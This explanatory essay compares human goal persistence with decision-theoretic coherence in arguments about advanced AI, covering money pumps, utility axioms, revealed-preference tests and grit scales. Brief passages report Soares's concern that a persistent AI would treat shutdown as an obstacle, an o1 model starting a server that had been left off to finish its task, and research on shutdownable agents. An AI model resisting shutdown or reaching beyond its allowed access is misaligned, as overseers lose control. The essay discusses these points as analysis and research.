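# Human Goal Persistence and the Formal Coherence of AI Agents

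## Why is human persistence compared with the coherence of AI systems?

Goal persistence is continued effort towards a goal despite obstacles, boredom or setbacks. Psychologists treat it as part of personality and have tried to measure it since the early twentieth century. In decision theory, by contrast, coherence means that a person's preferences obey certain rules of consistency. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, for instance, should also prefer tea to water. Both ideas come up in the debate about how dangerous advanced AI might become, because writers on both sides use what people are like to predict what machines will be like.

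Two common arguments compare human persistence with the coherence of AI systems. Some people reason that determined people get further in life than others, so a coherent AI system will be powerful. Others reason that humans dominate the planet despite being inconsistent, so a powerful AI system need not be coherent. Both arguments use "consistent" in one sense for people and in another for AI systems.

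### The argument from determination

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, made a version of this argument for AI. He reasoned that long projects take place in a large and surprising world where something always goes wrong, so a planner that switches to a new target after every setback will not reliably hit its original one. Whatever does succeed at long projects must keep turning back towards its target. Soares calls this pattern "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, meaning that anyone can observe it from outside and that it implies nothing about feelings. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might begin to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. He supports the argument with the example of humans, who kept finding new ways to eat even after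 they had hunted a prey animal to extinction. He worries that such a machine may pursue a target its developers never intended, and that their attempt to shut it down would be one more obstacle for it to get around.

In their 2025 book, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky expect future AI to show the same persistence, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. One of their examples is o1, an OpenAI model whose task was to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had mistakenly left one server off. The model found an open port, started the server and completed the task.

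Some measurements also support the idea. *AutoLab* (2026), a benchmark of research and engineering tasks that take hours, tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on their own and adjust to the results. The best predictor of success was how persistently an agent tested, edited and tried again. Most of the leading models tested stopped too early or used up their budget without submitting anything. This is evidence about persistence within a single task, not about whether the same agents' preferences would form a consistent ranking.

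The claim about rankings comes from a separate argument, which *There are no coherence theorems* sets out in three steps. First, certain theorems are supposed to show that an agent is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards than others available to it, unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility (choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average value). Second, sufficiently advanced agents will not choose such strategies. Third, it follows that they can be represented as maximizing expected utility. None of these steps concerns obstacles or long projects, but people often use "coherence" for both things at once. For example, when they talk about training an AI model to stay coherent over longer stretches of work, they mean that it should stay on task.

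The word "want" can similarly shift in meaning. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that a system may propose good strategies for whatever goal its prompt contains and revise them when obstacles come up. Its user can then change what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Fears about AI concern wants that nobody can control or test, and the commenter called the step from the first kind of want to the second "a sleight of hand".

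### The argument from human inconsistency

The rival argument got its popular name from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023) by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher. He thinks the fear of a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal rests on an unstated assumption that the machine would be "supercoherent", or far more coherent in its behaviour than any person or institution. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, he observes, yet they are "total hot messes" who have conflicting goals, change them over time and sabotage themselves. He conjectures that behaviour grows less coherent as intelligence rises, offers a small survey of fellow scientists as first evidence, and infers that superhuman pursuit of a wrong goal is unlikely.

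*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that neither humans nor other animals are strongly coherent, and that the focus on strongly coherent machines was probably a mistake. The AI company Anthropic suggested on its research blog in 2026 that AI might fail as humans often do, "by being a hot mess".

Some people find the same premise alarming. A reader of *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a summary of Sohl-Dickstein's post, granted that humans sabotage themselves, "but they still control the earth", and added that the fate of gorillas depends on them. On this view, incoherence would not make a superintelligence safe. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, takes a position in between. She argues that maximizing a utility function perfectly would take more computation than any physical system can perform, so people are at best "pseudo-agents", which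 push towards certain outcomes without taking every effective opportunity. She adds that people already resemble utility maximizers closely enough to be alarming.

A "hot mess" here is an entity that lacks coherence. When Sohl-Dickstein asked his colleagues about coherence, he combined three things in one question: how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. An entity can have one of these properties without the others. Someone with a dozen unrelated hobbies is hard to describe with one simple goal, but need not be working against herself in any of them. The human achievements that make the argument interesting seem to depend on a fourth property, persistence in working toward a goal. Nobody builds roads and helicopters by accident, as a commenter noted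 in the online discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*.

### A founder who fits both arguments

Ruth, a hypothetical founder, has run the same company for twenty years, through a lawsuit and two near-bankruptcies. She has also broken every diet she ever began. She now needs a head of sales and compares three candidates, two at a time, on experience, references and cost. In each comparison she prefers the candidate who is better on two of the three.

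| | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Adams | Baker | Clark |
| References | Baker | Clark | Adams |
| Cost | Clark | Adams | Baker |

Ruth prefers Adams to Baker on experience and cost, Baker to Clark on experience and references, and Clark to Adams on references and cost. Each preference is sensible, but together they form a cycle, so whomever she hires, she prefers another candidate.

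Someone who believes in determination can cite Ruth as proof that consistency helps, since she stuck with one company and it survived. Someone who believes people are inconsistent can cite her too, since she succeeded even though she cannot keep to a diet or rank three people. These claims are compatible because one is about her twenty years of effort and the other is about her meals and her hiring. Her success doesn't show which of these habits helped her, which harmed her and which made no difference. Calling an AI system "as consistent as Ruth" is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that the system never drops a task, that its choices are circular, or both.

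### Preferences, goals and traits

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. A utility is a number assigned to an option, with higher numbers for preferred options. It doesn't have to measure pleasure or money. No utilities can represent Ruth's circular preferences among the three candidates, because Adams would need a higher number than Baker, Baker a higher number than Clark, and Clark a higher number than Adams.

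When outcomes are uncertain, an expected-utility maximizer compares actions by their expected utility. Suppose Ruth can either sign a safe contract with a utility of 40 or launch a product that has an even chance of a utility of 100 or 0. The launch has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, so an expected-utility maximizer would launch. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes the same procedure, in which an agent assigns a value to each outcome and a probability to each outcome given each action, then always takes the action with the highest average value.

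A goal is an outcome that someone works towards, so a preference alone is not a goal. Most people prefer sunshine to rain, for example, but few act on that preference.

Psychologists study persistence as a personality trait, a lasting tendency to behave, think or feel in a certain way that varies between people. Persistence in this sense means pursuing goals one values over months and years. Early researchers tested for it in the laboratory with tasks such as holding out an arm or working on unsolvable anagrams. It is not known whether persisting at such tasks for a few minutes reflects the same trait, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *True Grit*.

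Research on traits describes groups of people, and it commonly uses two statistics. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If a country's men average 178 centimetres in height with a standard deviation of 7, about two-thirds of them are between 171 and 185 centimetres tall. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. At a correlation of 0.3, people who score one standard deviation above average on the first measure score, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above average on the second, but many individuals don't fit the pattern. Someone like Ruth could therefore exist whether or not persistent people tend to have coherent preferences, and a correlation would not show what causes what.

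Researchers now apply methods from psychology to AI systems. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* starts from the hypothesis that "persistence" and "adaptability", among other abilities, underlie an AI agent's success at long tasks. In its preliminary results, agents' scores on a simple adaptability test based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. Whether these psychological terms describe the same properties in AI agents as in humans is a separate question.

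### Five properties that go by the name of consistency

At least five different things can make someone "consistent":

- Preference coherence: preferences or choices obey the axioms of a utility theory. AI Impacts has an example of someone who lacks it, a person who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. This person would pay a little for each swap and end up with the first fruit again and less money.
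- Dynamic consistency: people carry out the plan they preferred earlier when nothing relevant has changed except the date. A student who decides on Monday to revise on Saturday, and on Saturday revises, has it. Ruth, who on Sunday resolves to skip Friday's dessert and on Friday orders it, does not.
- Goal persistence: someone fails the driving test three times and books a fourth lesson that same week.
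- Goal stability: people have the same goals later as they had earlier. A woman who wanted a farm at twenty and still wants one at forty has a stable goal, even if she has never looked at a field.
- Giving the same answer twice: a teacher marks an essay, marks it again a month later without remembering it, and arrives at the same grade.

Persistence and stability are easy to confuse, because quitting can look the same whichever one a person lacks. The philosophers Paul and Morton (2016) focus on people who abandon a pursuit while still valuing it about as much as ever. If Ruth had sold her company because she no longer cared about it, her goal would have changed, whereas selling it while caring as much as before would have shown a lack of persistence, or what Paul and Morton call grit. They suspect that people who quit in this second way often do so mainly because they have lost confidence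 that further effort will succeed, rather than because they lack willpower.

The last property on the list has caused the most confusion in recent writing about AI. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt the same task many times and split its error into a steady bias and a variation between attempts (error = bias² + variance). Their measure, error incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. For example, suppose two people repeatedly estimate the length of a 60-minute drive. One always answers 70, and the other answers 50 half the time and 70 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first person's error is all bias, which gives an error incoherence of 0, and the second person's is all variance, which gives 1.

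Neither number measures whether these people have circular preferences or give up easily. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) makes that objection with two extreme cases. A model that rarely errs, but errs randomly when it does, gets a very high incoherence score, while a rock counts as extremely coherent. A member of the research team, replying on its behalf, agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

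Once these properties are distinguished, each finding about Ruth and people like her is evidence about the property it measures, not about "coherent AI" as a whole. A study of whether persistent people earn more concerns goal persistence. An experiment in which successful people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A concerns preference coherence. Such findings matter for AI only if some claim about AI depends on the property measured and the result would carry over to a machine, which might differ from people in whatever produced it.

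## What does coherence require in decision theory?

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out the best-known axioms for coherent preferences in the 1940s. The axioms concern preferences over lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. For example, leaving an umbrella at home is a lottery with perhaps a 20% chance of staying dry and an 80% chance of getting wet.

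### The four axioms and the theorem

The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives the axioms in roughly this form, for any lotteries A, B and C:

- Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some gamble between A and C to having B for certain, and it prefers B for certain to some other, worse gamble between A and C.
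- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B when both gambles would otherwise give it C.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate independence, even though it seems reasonable. In each choice, a person picks the safe or the risky option, and a random draw then determines the column.

| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
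|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| First choice, risky | 1 million | 5 million | nothing |
| Second choice, safe | nothing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Second choice, risky | nothing | 5 million | nothing |

Many people choose the safer option in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. But within each choice, both options give the same result in the 89% column, so independence requires people to ignore that column. The other two columns are the same in both choices, so anyone who prefers the safer option in one choice should also prefer it in the other.

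Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if the agent always acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The proof also shows how to assign utilities. Suppose someone's best possible outcome is a week by the sea, her worst is a parking fine, and dinner out is somewhere in between. We can give the week a utility of 1 and the fine a utility of 0. The continuity axiom implies that she is indifferent between dinner for certain and some gamble between the week and the fine. Dinner's utility is the probability of the week in that gamble, so if the probability is 30%, dinner has a utility of 0.3.

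Independence then lets us replace the dinner with the gamble in any larger lottery. For example, she values an even chance of the dinner or the week as much as a 0.65 chance of the week (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1). Every lottery reduces to a single number in this way, and she prefers the lottery with the higher number. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, like the zero point and degree size on a thermometer. Multiplying all the utilities by ten would not change her choices.

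Some writers require fewer than all four axioms for coherence. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) calls an AI model's preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive, and treats expected utility as a further property.

### The money pump

The theorem doesn't show why an agent should obey the axioms. The usual argument for obeying them is the money pump. In this example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 euro to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, and a trader offers it three swaps.

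| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 1 euro |
| 2 | C | B | 2 euros |
| 3 | B | A | 3 euros |

The agent now has A again and is 3 euros poorer, although it preferred what it received at every step. The trader can then repeat the same trades. Ruth, the hypothetical founder who ranked three job candidates in a circle, could lose money in the same way to a recruiter who charged her for each change of mind.

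### Scoring coherence in real choices

Economists usually study coherence by looking at what people buy. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she likes the first at least as much. These comparisons can form a chain, as when she chooses basket 1 over basket 2 and basket 2 over basket 3. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) requires that if such a chain leads from basket 1 to basket 3, she never buys basket 3 when basket 1 costs less.

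The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of budget choices satisfies the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) if and only if some utility function can account for all of them, as Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*. The function must give more utility to larger baskets, because a function that gave every basket the same utility could account for any choices.

For example, suppose apples cost 1 euro a kilo this week and pears cost 2, and a shopper buys 2 kilos of apples and 4 of pears. Next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 kilos of apples and 2 of pears.

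| | Cost of 2 kg apples, 4 kg pears | Cost of 4 kg apples, 2 kg pears |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apples 1 euro, pears 2 euros | 10 euros (bought) | 8 euros |
| Week 2: apples 2 euros, pears 1 euro | 8 euros | 10 euros (bought) |

Each week she spent 10 euros when the other week's basket would have cost 8. Her first choice implies that she prefers the basket with more pears, and her second implies the opposite, so she violates GARP. Her mistake was to buy more of whichever fruit was more expensive. If she had bought 4 kilos of the cheaper fruit and 3 of the more expensive one each week, she would still have spent 10 euros, but the other week's basket would have cost 11, so her choices would not have conflicted.

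The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious such conflicts are. It counts a basket as rejected only if its price was at most some fraction *e* of what the shopper spent, and the CCEI is the largest *e* at which no conflict remains. At *e* = 1 the shopper's choices conflict, since each rejected basket cost 8 euros and she spent 10. At *e* = 0.8 the limit falls to 8 euros, and the conflict disappears because neither rejected basket is cheaper than that. The conflict returns at any higher *e*, so her CCEI is 0.8. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) interprets a score of 0.95 to mean that, for some utility function, the person prefers each basket she chose to every basket more than 5% cheaper.

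Another measure, the money pump index, is the share of such a shopper's spending that a trader could gain. He could buy each basket in the week when it costs 8 euros and sell it to her in the week when she pays 10. He would make 4 euros from the 20 she spends, so the index is 0.2. According to Andrews, this index avoids a flaw in the CCEI, which can be 1 even though the choices violate GARP if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Such ties are extremely unlikely when prices are drawn at random.

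These scores may also depend on the situation as much as the person. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between people's scores in an experiment and the same people's scores based on their supermarket purchases.

A perfect CCEI doesn't show that someone maximizes expected utility. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, each person made 22 choices about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts. The tokens had different cash values in the two accounts, and each account had a 50% chance of being the one that paid out. If the accounts were red and blue, someone who likes red might put every token in the red one, even when blue tokens were worth twice as much. Her choices would satisfy GARP perfectly, because they fit a utility function that gives enormous weight to money in the red account. But putting every token in blue would sometimes have given her the same chance of a prize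 twice as large. No one who knows the odds, prefers more money to less and maximizes expected utility would put every token in red in those cases.

GARP tests whether some utility function fits the choices, but expected utility needs a stricter test. Andrews describes one by the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, which checks whether one set of beliefs about the odds and one utility function for money can together explain every choice.

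### The argument that advanced AI will be coherent

The money pump is also the basis for predicting that sufficiently advanced AI will behave as if it maximized expected utility. According to Bales, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro first suggested this in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. An agent that loses resources for nothing is less competent, and developers will put enormous effort into making advanced AI competent. They will work on competence directly and drop the systems that perform worse, and AI will help to improve its successors. This should remove the wasteful patterns.

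### Does any behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this prediction doesn't rule out any behavior by a machine. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out his argument before replying to it. For any agent, such as a robot that lies on the ground and twitches, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to the action it would take after each possible history of the world and 0 to every other action. The robot maximizes this function perfectly, so it is "coherent" even though it isn't pursuing anything and poses no threat.

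We can excuse the victim of the money pump in the same way. Perhaps the agent prefers C to A at one o'clock, B to C at two o'clock and A to B at three o'clock. "A at one o'clock" and "A at three o'clock" are then different outcomes, so the preferences are not circular. People do have preferences of this kind. In Grace's example, someone who flies to Paris and back ends up at home with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to go to Paris for a bit.

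Bales agrees that we could predict nothing about an AI system's behaviour if we knew only that it maximizes expected utility. The claim becomes informative once we limit what the system could plausibly value. Tests of coherence in people rely on such limits too. The fruit shopper fails GARP only because the test treats a kilo of pears as the same thing in both weeks. If "pears in week 1" were a separate good, her choices would not conflict.

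Shah thinks people may well build AI systems that pursue goals, though for reasons the theorem doesn't supply, and he did not conclude that advanced AI would be harmless. Training could supply one such reason. If developers reward a system for the state of the world at the end of a task, going round in circles will reduce its reward.

Grace replies that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, whereas a forecast concerns what is likely. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more common without ruling any out. She also replies that an agent whose behaviour looks coherent from outside may be in conflict inside. She imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6, a dollar more than at first, and still can't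 go to morning classes. Some utility function would justify this sequence. But if the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to keep her money, and weights these aims differently in each comparison, then the assistant and its makers both have a reason to change it.

Grace expects such an agent to end up similar to what it was before, but less conflicted. If it sometimes trades a red ball for ten blue ones and sometimes for fifteen, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is unlikely to start valuing one particular sequence of trades, or to fall into meaningless behaviour such as twitching. It will also waste less, and so push harder towards whatever it already favoured, much as a company gets further under one chief executive than under three who take turns and disagree.

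This is a plausible account of the direction of change, but it doesn't give the speed. Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. People still fail Allais's test. AI Impacts likewise finds only that there is some pressure towards coherence, and that it arguably makes an AI system more goal-directed if the system already has some goals.

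### Must an agent be able to compare everything?

The prediction also depends on theorems that supposedly link needless loss to a failure to maximize expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem establishes this link. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about what follows from its axioms, not about losses. Other theorems concern guaranteed losses, but only those that result from inconsistent beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that rain and no rain are each 60% likely would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a euro if it rains and 60 cents for one that pays a euro if it doesn't, and so lose 20 cents either way. The complete class theorem comes closest because it connects avoiding needless loss with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

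Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Suppose Ruth can have either her grandmother's ring or a trip to Japan, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a euro to the trip would make her choose it. But she may find the two so different that the euro doesn't change her preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility. Since Ruth prefers neither option, the two would need equal utility, but then she would prefer the trip with the extra euro to the ring.

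A money pump exists for gaps in preference. Ruth starts with the trip plus 1 euro. She doesn't prefer it to the ring, so she might swap it for the ring. She doesn't prefer the ring to the trip alone, so she might then swap the ring for the trip, which would leave her a euro poorer than when she started.

Thornley points out, however, that her preferences don't force her to make both swaps. She can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down, and this never requires her to act against a preference. After swapping the trip plus a euro for the ring, she refuses to swap the ring for the trip alone. Thornley's general proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance which swaps are coming, and that she can reason backwards from the last one. The theorems do hold for agents with complete preferences, so some of his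 critics consider this a dispute about words. But anyone making the prediction still has to show that advanced AI will have complete preferences. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is only to predict behaviour, though he doesn't defend this at length.

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell try to show that gaps in an agent's preferences leave it worse off even if it avoids the money pump. They picture such an agent as a committee whose members can each veto a change. In their example, the two of them share a pizza and are sometimes offered another topping, which they accept only if both prefer it.

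| Topping | Wentworth's utility | Lorell's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree in advance that each will sometimes give up his veto, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They would then have mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. If the agreement moved 10 percentage points from mushroom to pepperoni, each would gain 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with such gaps in its preferences has an incentive to fill them, and that doing so will make it a utility maximizer.

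They also list weaknesses in the argument, which they hoped someone else would turn into a rigorous proof. The two diners must have the same beliefs about which offers will come. The diners also plan ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade, which is odd for a single agent, though less odd if a designer sets its preferences beforehand.

By contrast, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), by Sami Petersen, proves that agents with incomplete preferences need not follow strategies that are worse by their own standards. This matters for safety because Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design an AI system that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. But an agent that avoids losses by remembering what it has turned down may gradually restrict its own choices until it behaves as if its preferences were complete. A critic in the discussion of the paper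 suspected that Petersen's rule imposes all these restrictions at the start. It is therefore unsettled whether gaps can last in a capable agent and still affect what it does.

Gaps also make coherence harder to measure. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of collecting human preference data for training AI, in which people must pick one of two answers even if they find the two incomparable. A fully rational person can then look irrational. If Ruth had to choose between the ring and the trip every day, she might pick the ring on Monday and the trip on Tuesday, and an observer could mistake her gap for carelessness.

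### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Even if money pumps justified every axiom, developers would still need a reason to make their systems immune to them. Bales doubts that the benefits of full immunity outweigh its drawbacks. He notes that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every director's own ranking is consistent. If one director judged Ruth's candidates by experience, another by references and a third by cost, the majority's preferences would form the same circle as hers. Boards keep voting this way even though their companies face fierce competition.

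Exploiting an agent's circular preferences takes someone who knows about them, wants to profit from them and has the right things to trade. Such a person usually has easier methods, such as fraud, threats or better information, which also work on perfectly coherent agents.

Immunity also takes effort and computation. Effort spent on removing circular preferences could instead go into teaching a system about finance, which might save it more money. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, considers it a serious drawback of the classical picture that an agent would need unlimited computing power to update its beliefs exactly and compare an exponentially large number of possible futures. An approximation needs less computation, but an approximate maximizer may still violate the axioms somewhere.

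More intelligence might make violations of the axioms more common. Bales cites the observation that many animals come close to satisfying the axioms that humans break. An agent that notices finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

He adds that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 1% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk or any smaller one. That may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because paying the penny does slightly reduce the risk.

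Bales thinks a weaker prediction survives. Development will push advanced AI towards behaving like an agent that can't be exploited, particularly in situations it meets often and where exploitation is a real danger. This is close to Grace's position, and it is about as much as the money pump argument can support. It gives some reason to expect that a trading system won't repeatedly buy back its own shares at a loss, but much less reason to expect that a single utility function will describe everything the system does.

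### What the axioms leave open

The axioms don't determine what an agent wants. A miser, a philanthropist, and someone whose only ambition is to count blades of grass can all obey the four axioms. Andrews, who proposes using such axioms to test and train AI models, warns that a model could satisfy them all and still have terrible beliefs and a terrible utility function.

The axioms also don't determine how hard an agent pursues what it wants. Two founders might both prefer a successful company to a failed one. One also prefers quitting to spending a year in court, and gives up at the first lawsuit. The other would rather spend ten years in court than quit. Both can be coherent. The size of their utilities doesn't measure their determination either, since multiplying all of one founder's utilities by ten wouldn't change her choices.

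Finally, the axioms apply only to an agent's preferences at one time. Someone who wants to be a surgeon today and a sailor tomorrow can satisfy all four axioms on both days. Ruling out such changes of mind, or preferences that reverse as a date approaches, would require a further assumption.

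## What do psychologists measure when they measure persistence and self-control?

Psychologists measure persistence and self-control mainly by giving people questionnaires or by setting them tasks and recording what they do. Scores from the two methods correlate only weakly, so the people who call themselves persistent are often not the ones who keep going longest in the laboratory. This suggests that the two methods don't measure the same trait.

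Persistence and self-control also differ from each other. The psychologist Angela Duckworth (2014) traces the distinction to the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who contrasted "self-denial" in the face of "hourly temptations" with the zeal and capacity for hard work he saw in high achievers. Self-control means acting on a longer-term goal when a more immediate temptation conflicts with it. A novelist who has written every morning for ten years but can't leave a box of chocolates unfinished is persistent, but has little self-control around chocolate.

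### The Grit Scale

Duckworth and three colleagues introduced the trait of grit in *Grit* (2007) and defined it as perseverance and passion for long-term goals. The *Short Grit Scale* (2009), by Duckworth and Patrick Quinn, has eight statements, which people rate from 1 (not like me at all) to 5 (very much like me). Four concern perseverance of effort, such as "I am a hard worker" and "Setbacks don't discourage me." The other four concern consistency of interests, such as "I often set a goal but later choose to pursue a different one." Agreeing with these indicates less grit, so researchers reverse the answers, turning a 5 into a 1, before averaging all eight.

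The average can hide big differences between effort and interest scores. Someone who works eighty hours a week but starts a new business every year might score 5 on every effort item and 1 on every interest item. Their average would be 3, the same as that of someone who scores 3 on every item.

A high score shows that people describe themselves as hard-working and steady. It doesn't show that their choices are coherent, because none of the eight statements is about whether their preferences are transitive. Ruth would probably get a high score despite her circular ranking of three job candidates. Someone who takes up a new goal every month would get a low score on consistency of interests, even if her preferences were transitive within each month. People who drop a goal for a good reason, such as finding a better one, also get lower scores.

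### Questionnaires on self-control and conscientiousness

June Tangney, Roy Baumeister and Angie Boone published the *Brief Self-Control Scale* in 2004. It has 13 statements, again with five possible answers. "I am good at resisting temptation" counts towards self-control, while "I have a hard time breaking bad habits" and "I am lazy" count against it.

A high score on a self-control measure may mean that someone resists temptation well or feels little temptation. A person who dislikes alcohol needs no self-control to refuse it. Some questionnaires measure the strength of people's impulses more directly, with items such as "I'll try anything once". *A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures* (Duckworth and Kern, 2011) combined the results of many studies and distinguished this desire for excitement from the ability to control impulses.

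Conscientiousness is broader. It is one of the Big Five, the five traits that psychologists most often use to summarize personality, and covers diligence, order, reliability and self-discipline. One well-established questionnaire divides it into organization, responsibility and productiveness, according to Schmidt, Lechner and Danner (2020), in *New wine in an old bottle?*

*Large Studies Reveal How Reference Bias Limits Policy Applications of Self-Report Measures*, by Lira, O'Brien and colleagues, includes a study in which about 22,000 school students answered 12 questions on conscientiousness. The questions covered qualities such as being tidy, dependable, careless, lazy and efficient, and only one was specifically about persistence. A student who gave herself the best score on the other eleven and the worst on that one would still average 4.7 out of 5. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee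 persistence, and none of the questions was about transitive preferences.

Another weakness of all these questionnaires is that people compare themselves with those around them. Lira and colleagues found that, among about 206,000 high school students in Mexico, those with better grades rated themselves as grittier. But among students with the same grades, those whose schoolmates had better grades rated their own grit lower. In another of their studies, students guessed how much time a classmate meant by "a lot of homework" on a weeknight, and those who shared classes with high achievers tended to guess longer times. A student can therefore get a high grit score partly because her classmates do little work.

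### Delay-of-gratification tasks

Tasks avoid the problem of relying on people to describe themselves. In a delay-of-gratification task, people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The psychologist Walter Mischel, who developed several such tasks from the late 1950s, asked children whether they would rather have ten dollars right away or thirty dollars after a month. Researchers now often summarize such choices with a discount rate, *k*. A reward of *A* dollars after a delay of *D* days is worth *A* / (1 + *kD*) dollars to the person today. Thirty dollars in 30 days is worth ten dollars now if *k* is about 0.067, so anyone with a higher *k* takes the ten.

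*Do behavioral measures of self-control assess construct-level variance?* (Dreves, Blackhart and McBee, 2020) found an average *k* of 0.023 among 191 American students. At that rate, the thirty dollars would be worth about 17.70 today, and the student would wait. The money in these questions was hypothetical, so the researchers also offered a real choice. Students had earned three research credits, which they could exchange for extra credit in a course. They could leave with those three, stay half an hour longer for another half credit, or stay an hour longer for another full credit. About 55% left at once, and 35% stayed the full hour.

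Choosing the smaller reward shows impatience, at least about that reward. It doesn't show incoherence, because someone who always prefers ten dollars now to thirty in a month can still have transitive preferences.

Mischel's best-known task is closer to a test of dynamic consistency, or keeping to an earlier plan. A child says she would rather have two marshmallows later than one now, then sits in front of the single marshmallow while the experimenter records how long she waits. If she eats it, she has abandoned her plan. But she may have had new information, since a child who expected to wait five minutes knows by the tenth that the wait is longer than she thought.

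### Tasks that time persistence

Lira and colleagues also used the Academic Diligence Task, which measures how long students keep at dull work. Students read that practising simple sums will make them better at solving problems. For the next 20 minutes, they can do single-digit subtractions on one side of a screen, or watch videos and play Tetris on the other. They can switch whenever they like, and nobody punishes them for playing. The software records how many subtractions they solve and how much of the time they spend on them. When the designers tried out the task, about 5% of students did nothing but watch videos and play.

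Dreves and colleagues used less pleasant tasks. Students had up to 30 minutes to work on unsolvable anagrams and gave up after 19 minutes on average. They also squeezed a handgrip until their grip loosened and a coin fell out (18 seconds on average), and kept a hand in ice water for as long as they could, up to three minutes (98 seconds on average).

A high score on these tasks shows that someone kept going for some minutes at something boring, painful or impossible, but not that they would keep going for years at something they care about. Giving up early on an unsolvable puzzle may even be good judgement. Time limits also hide differences between people, since over a third of the students reached the maximum time in the ice water.

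Heckman, Jagelka and Kautz (2019) point out in *Some Contributions of Economics to the Study of Personality* that performance on any task depends on incentives and on several skills at once, so a task score doesn't measure effort alone. Even IQ scores rise when the examiner gives sweets for correct answers. If an experimenter paid a euro for each subtraction, many of the Tetris players would probably switch to subtracting and be scored as diligent.

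### How well do the measures agree?

Duckworth and Kern combined 282 samples totaling 33,564 people, each of whom had taken at least two different measures of self-control. The measures included questionnaires, delay tasks and executive function tasks, which test mental control. In one executive function task, people press a key whenever a common signal appears but must hold back when a rare one does. The table gives the average correlations between types of measure. Where a row and column have the same name, the figure is for two different measures of that type.

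| | Self-rating | Rating by someone else | Delay task | Mental control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
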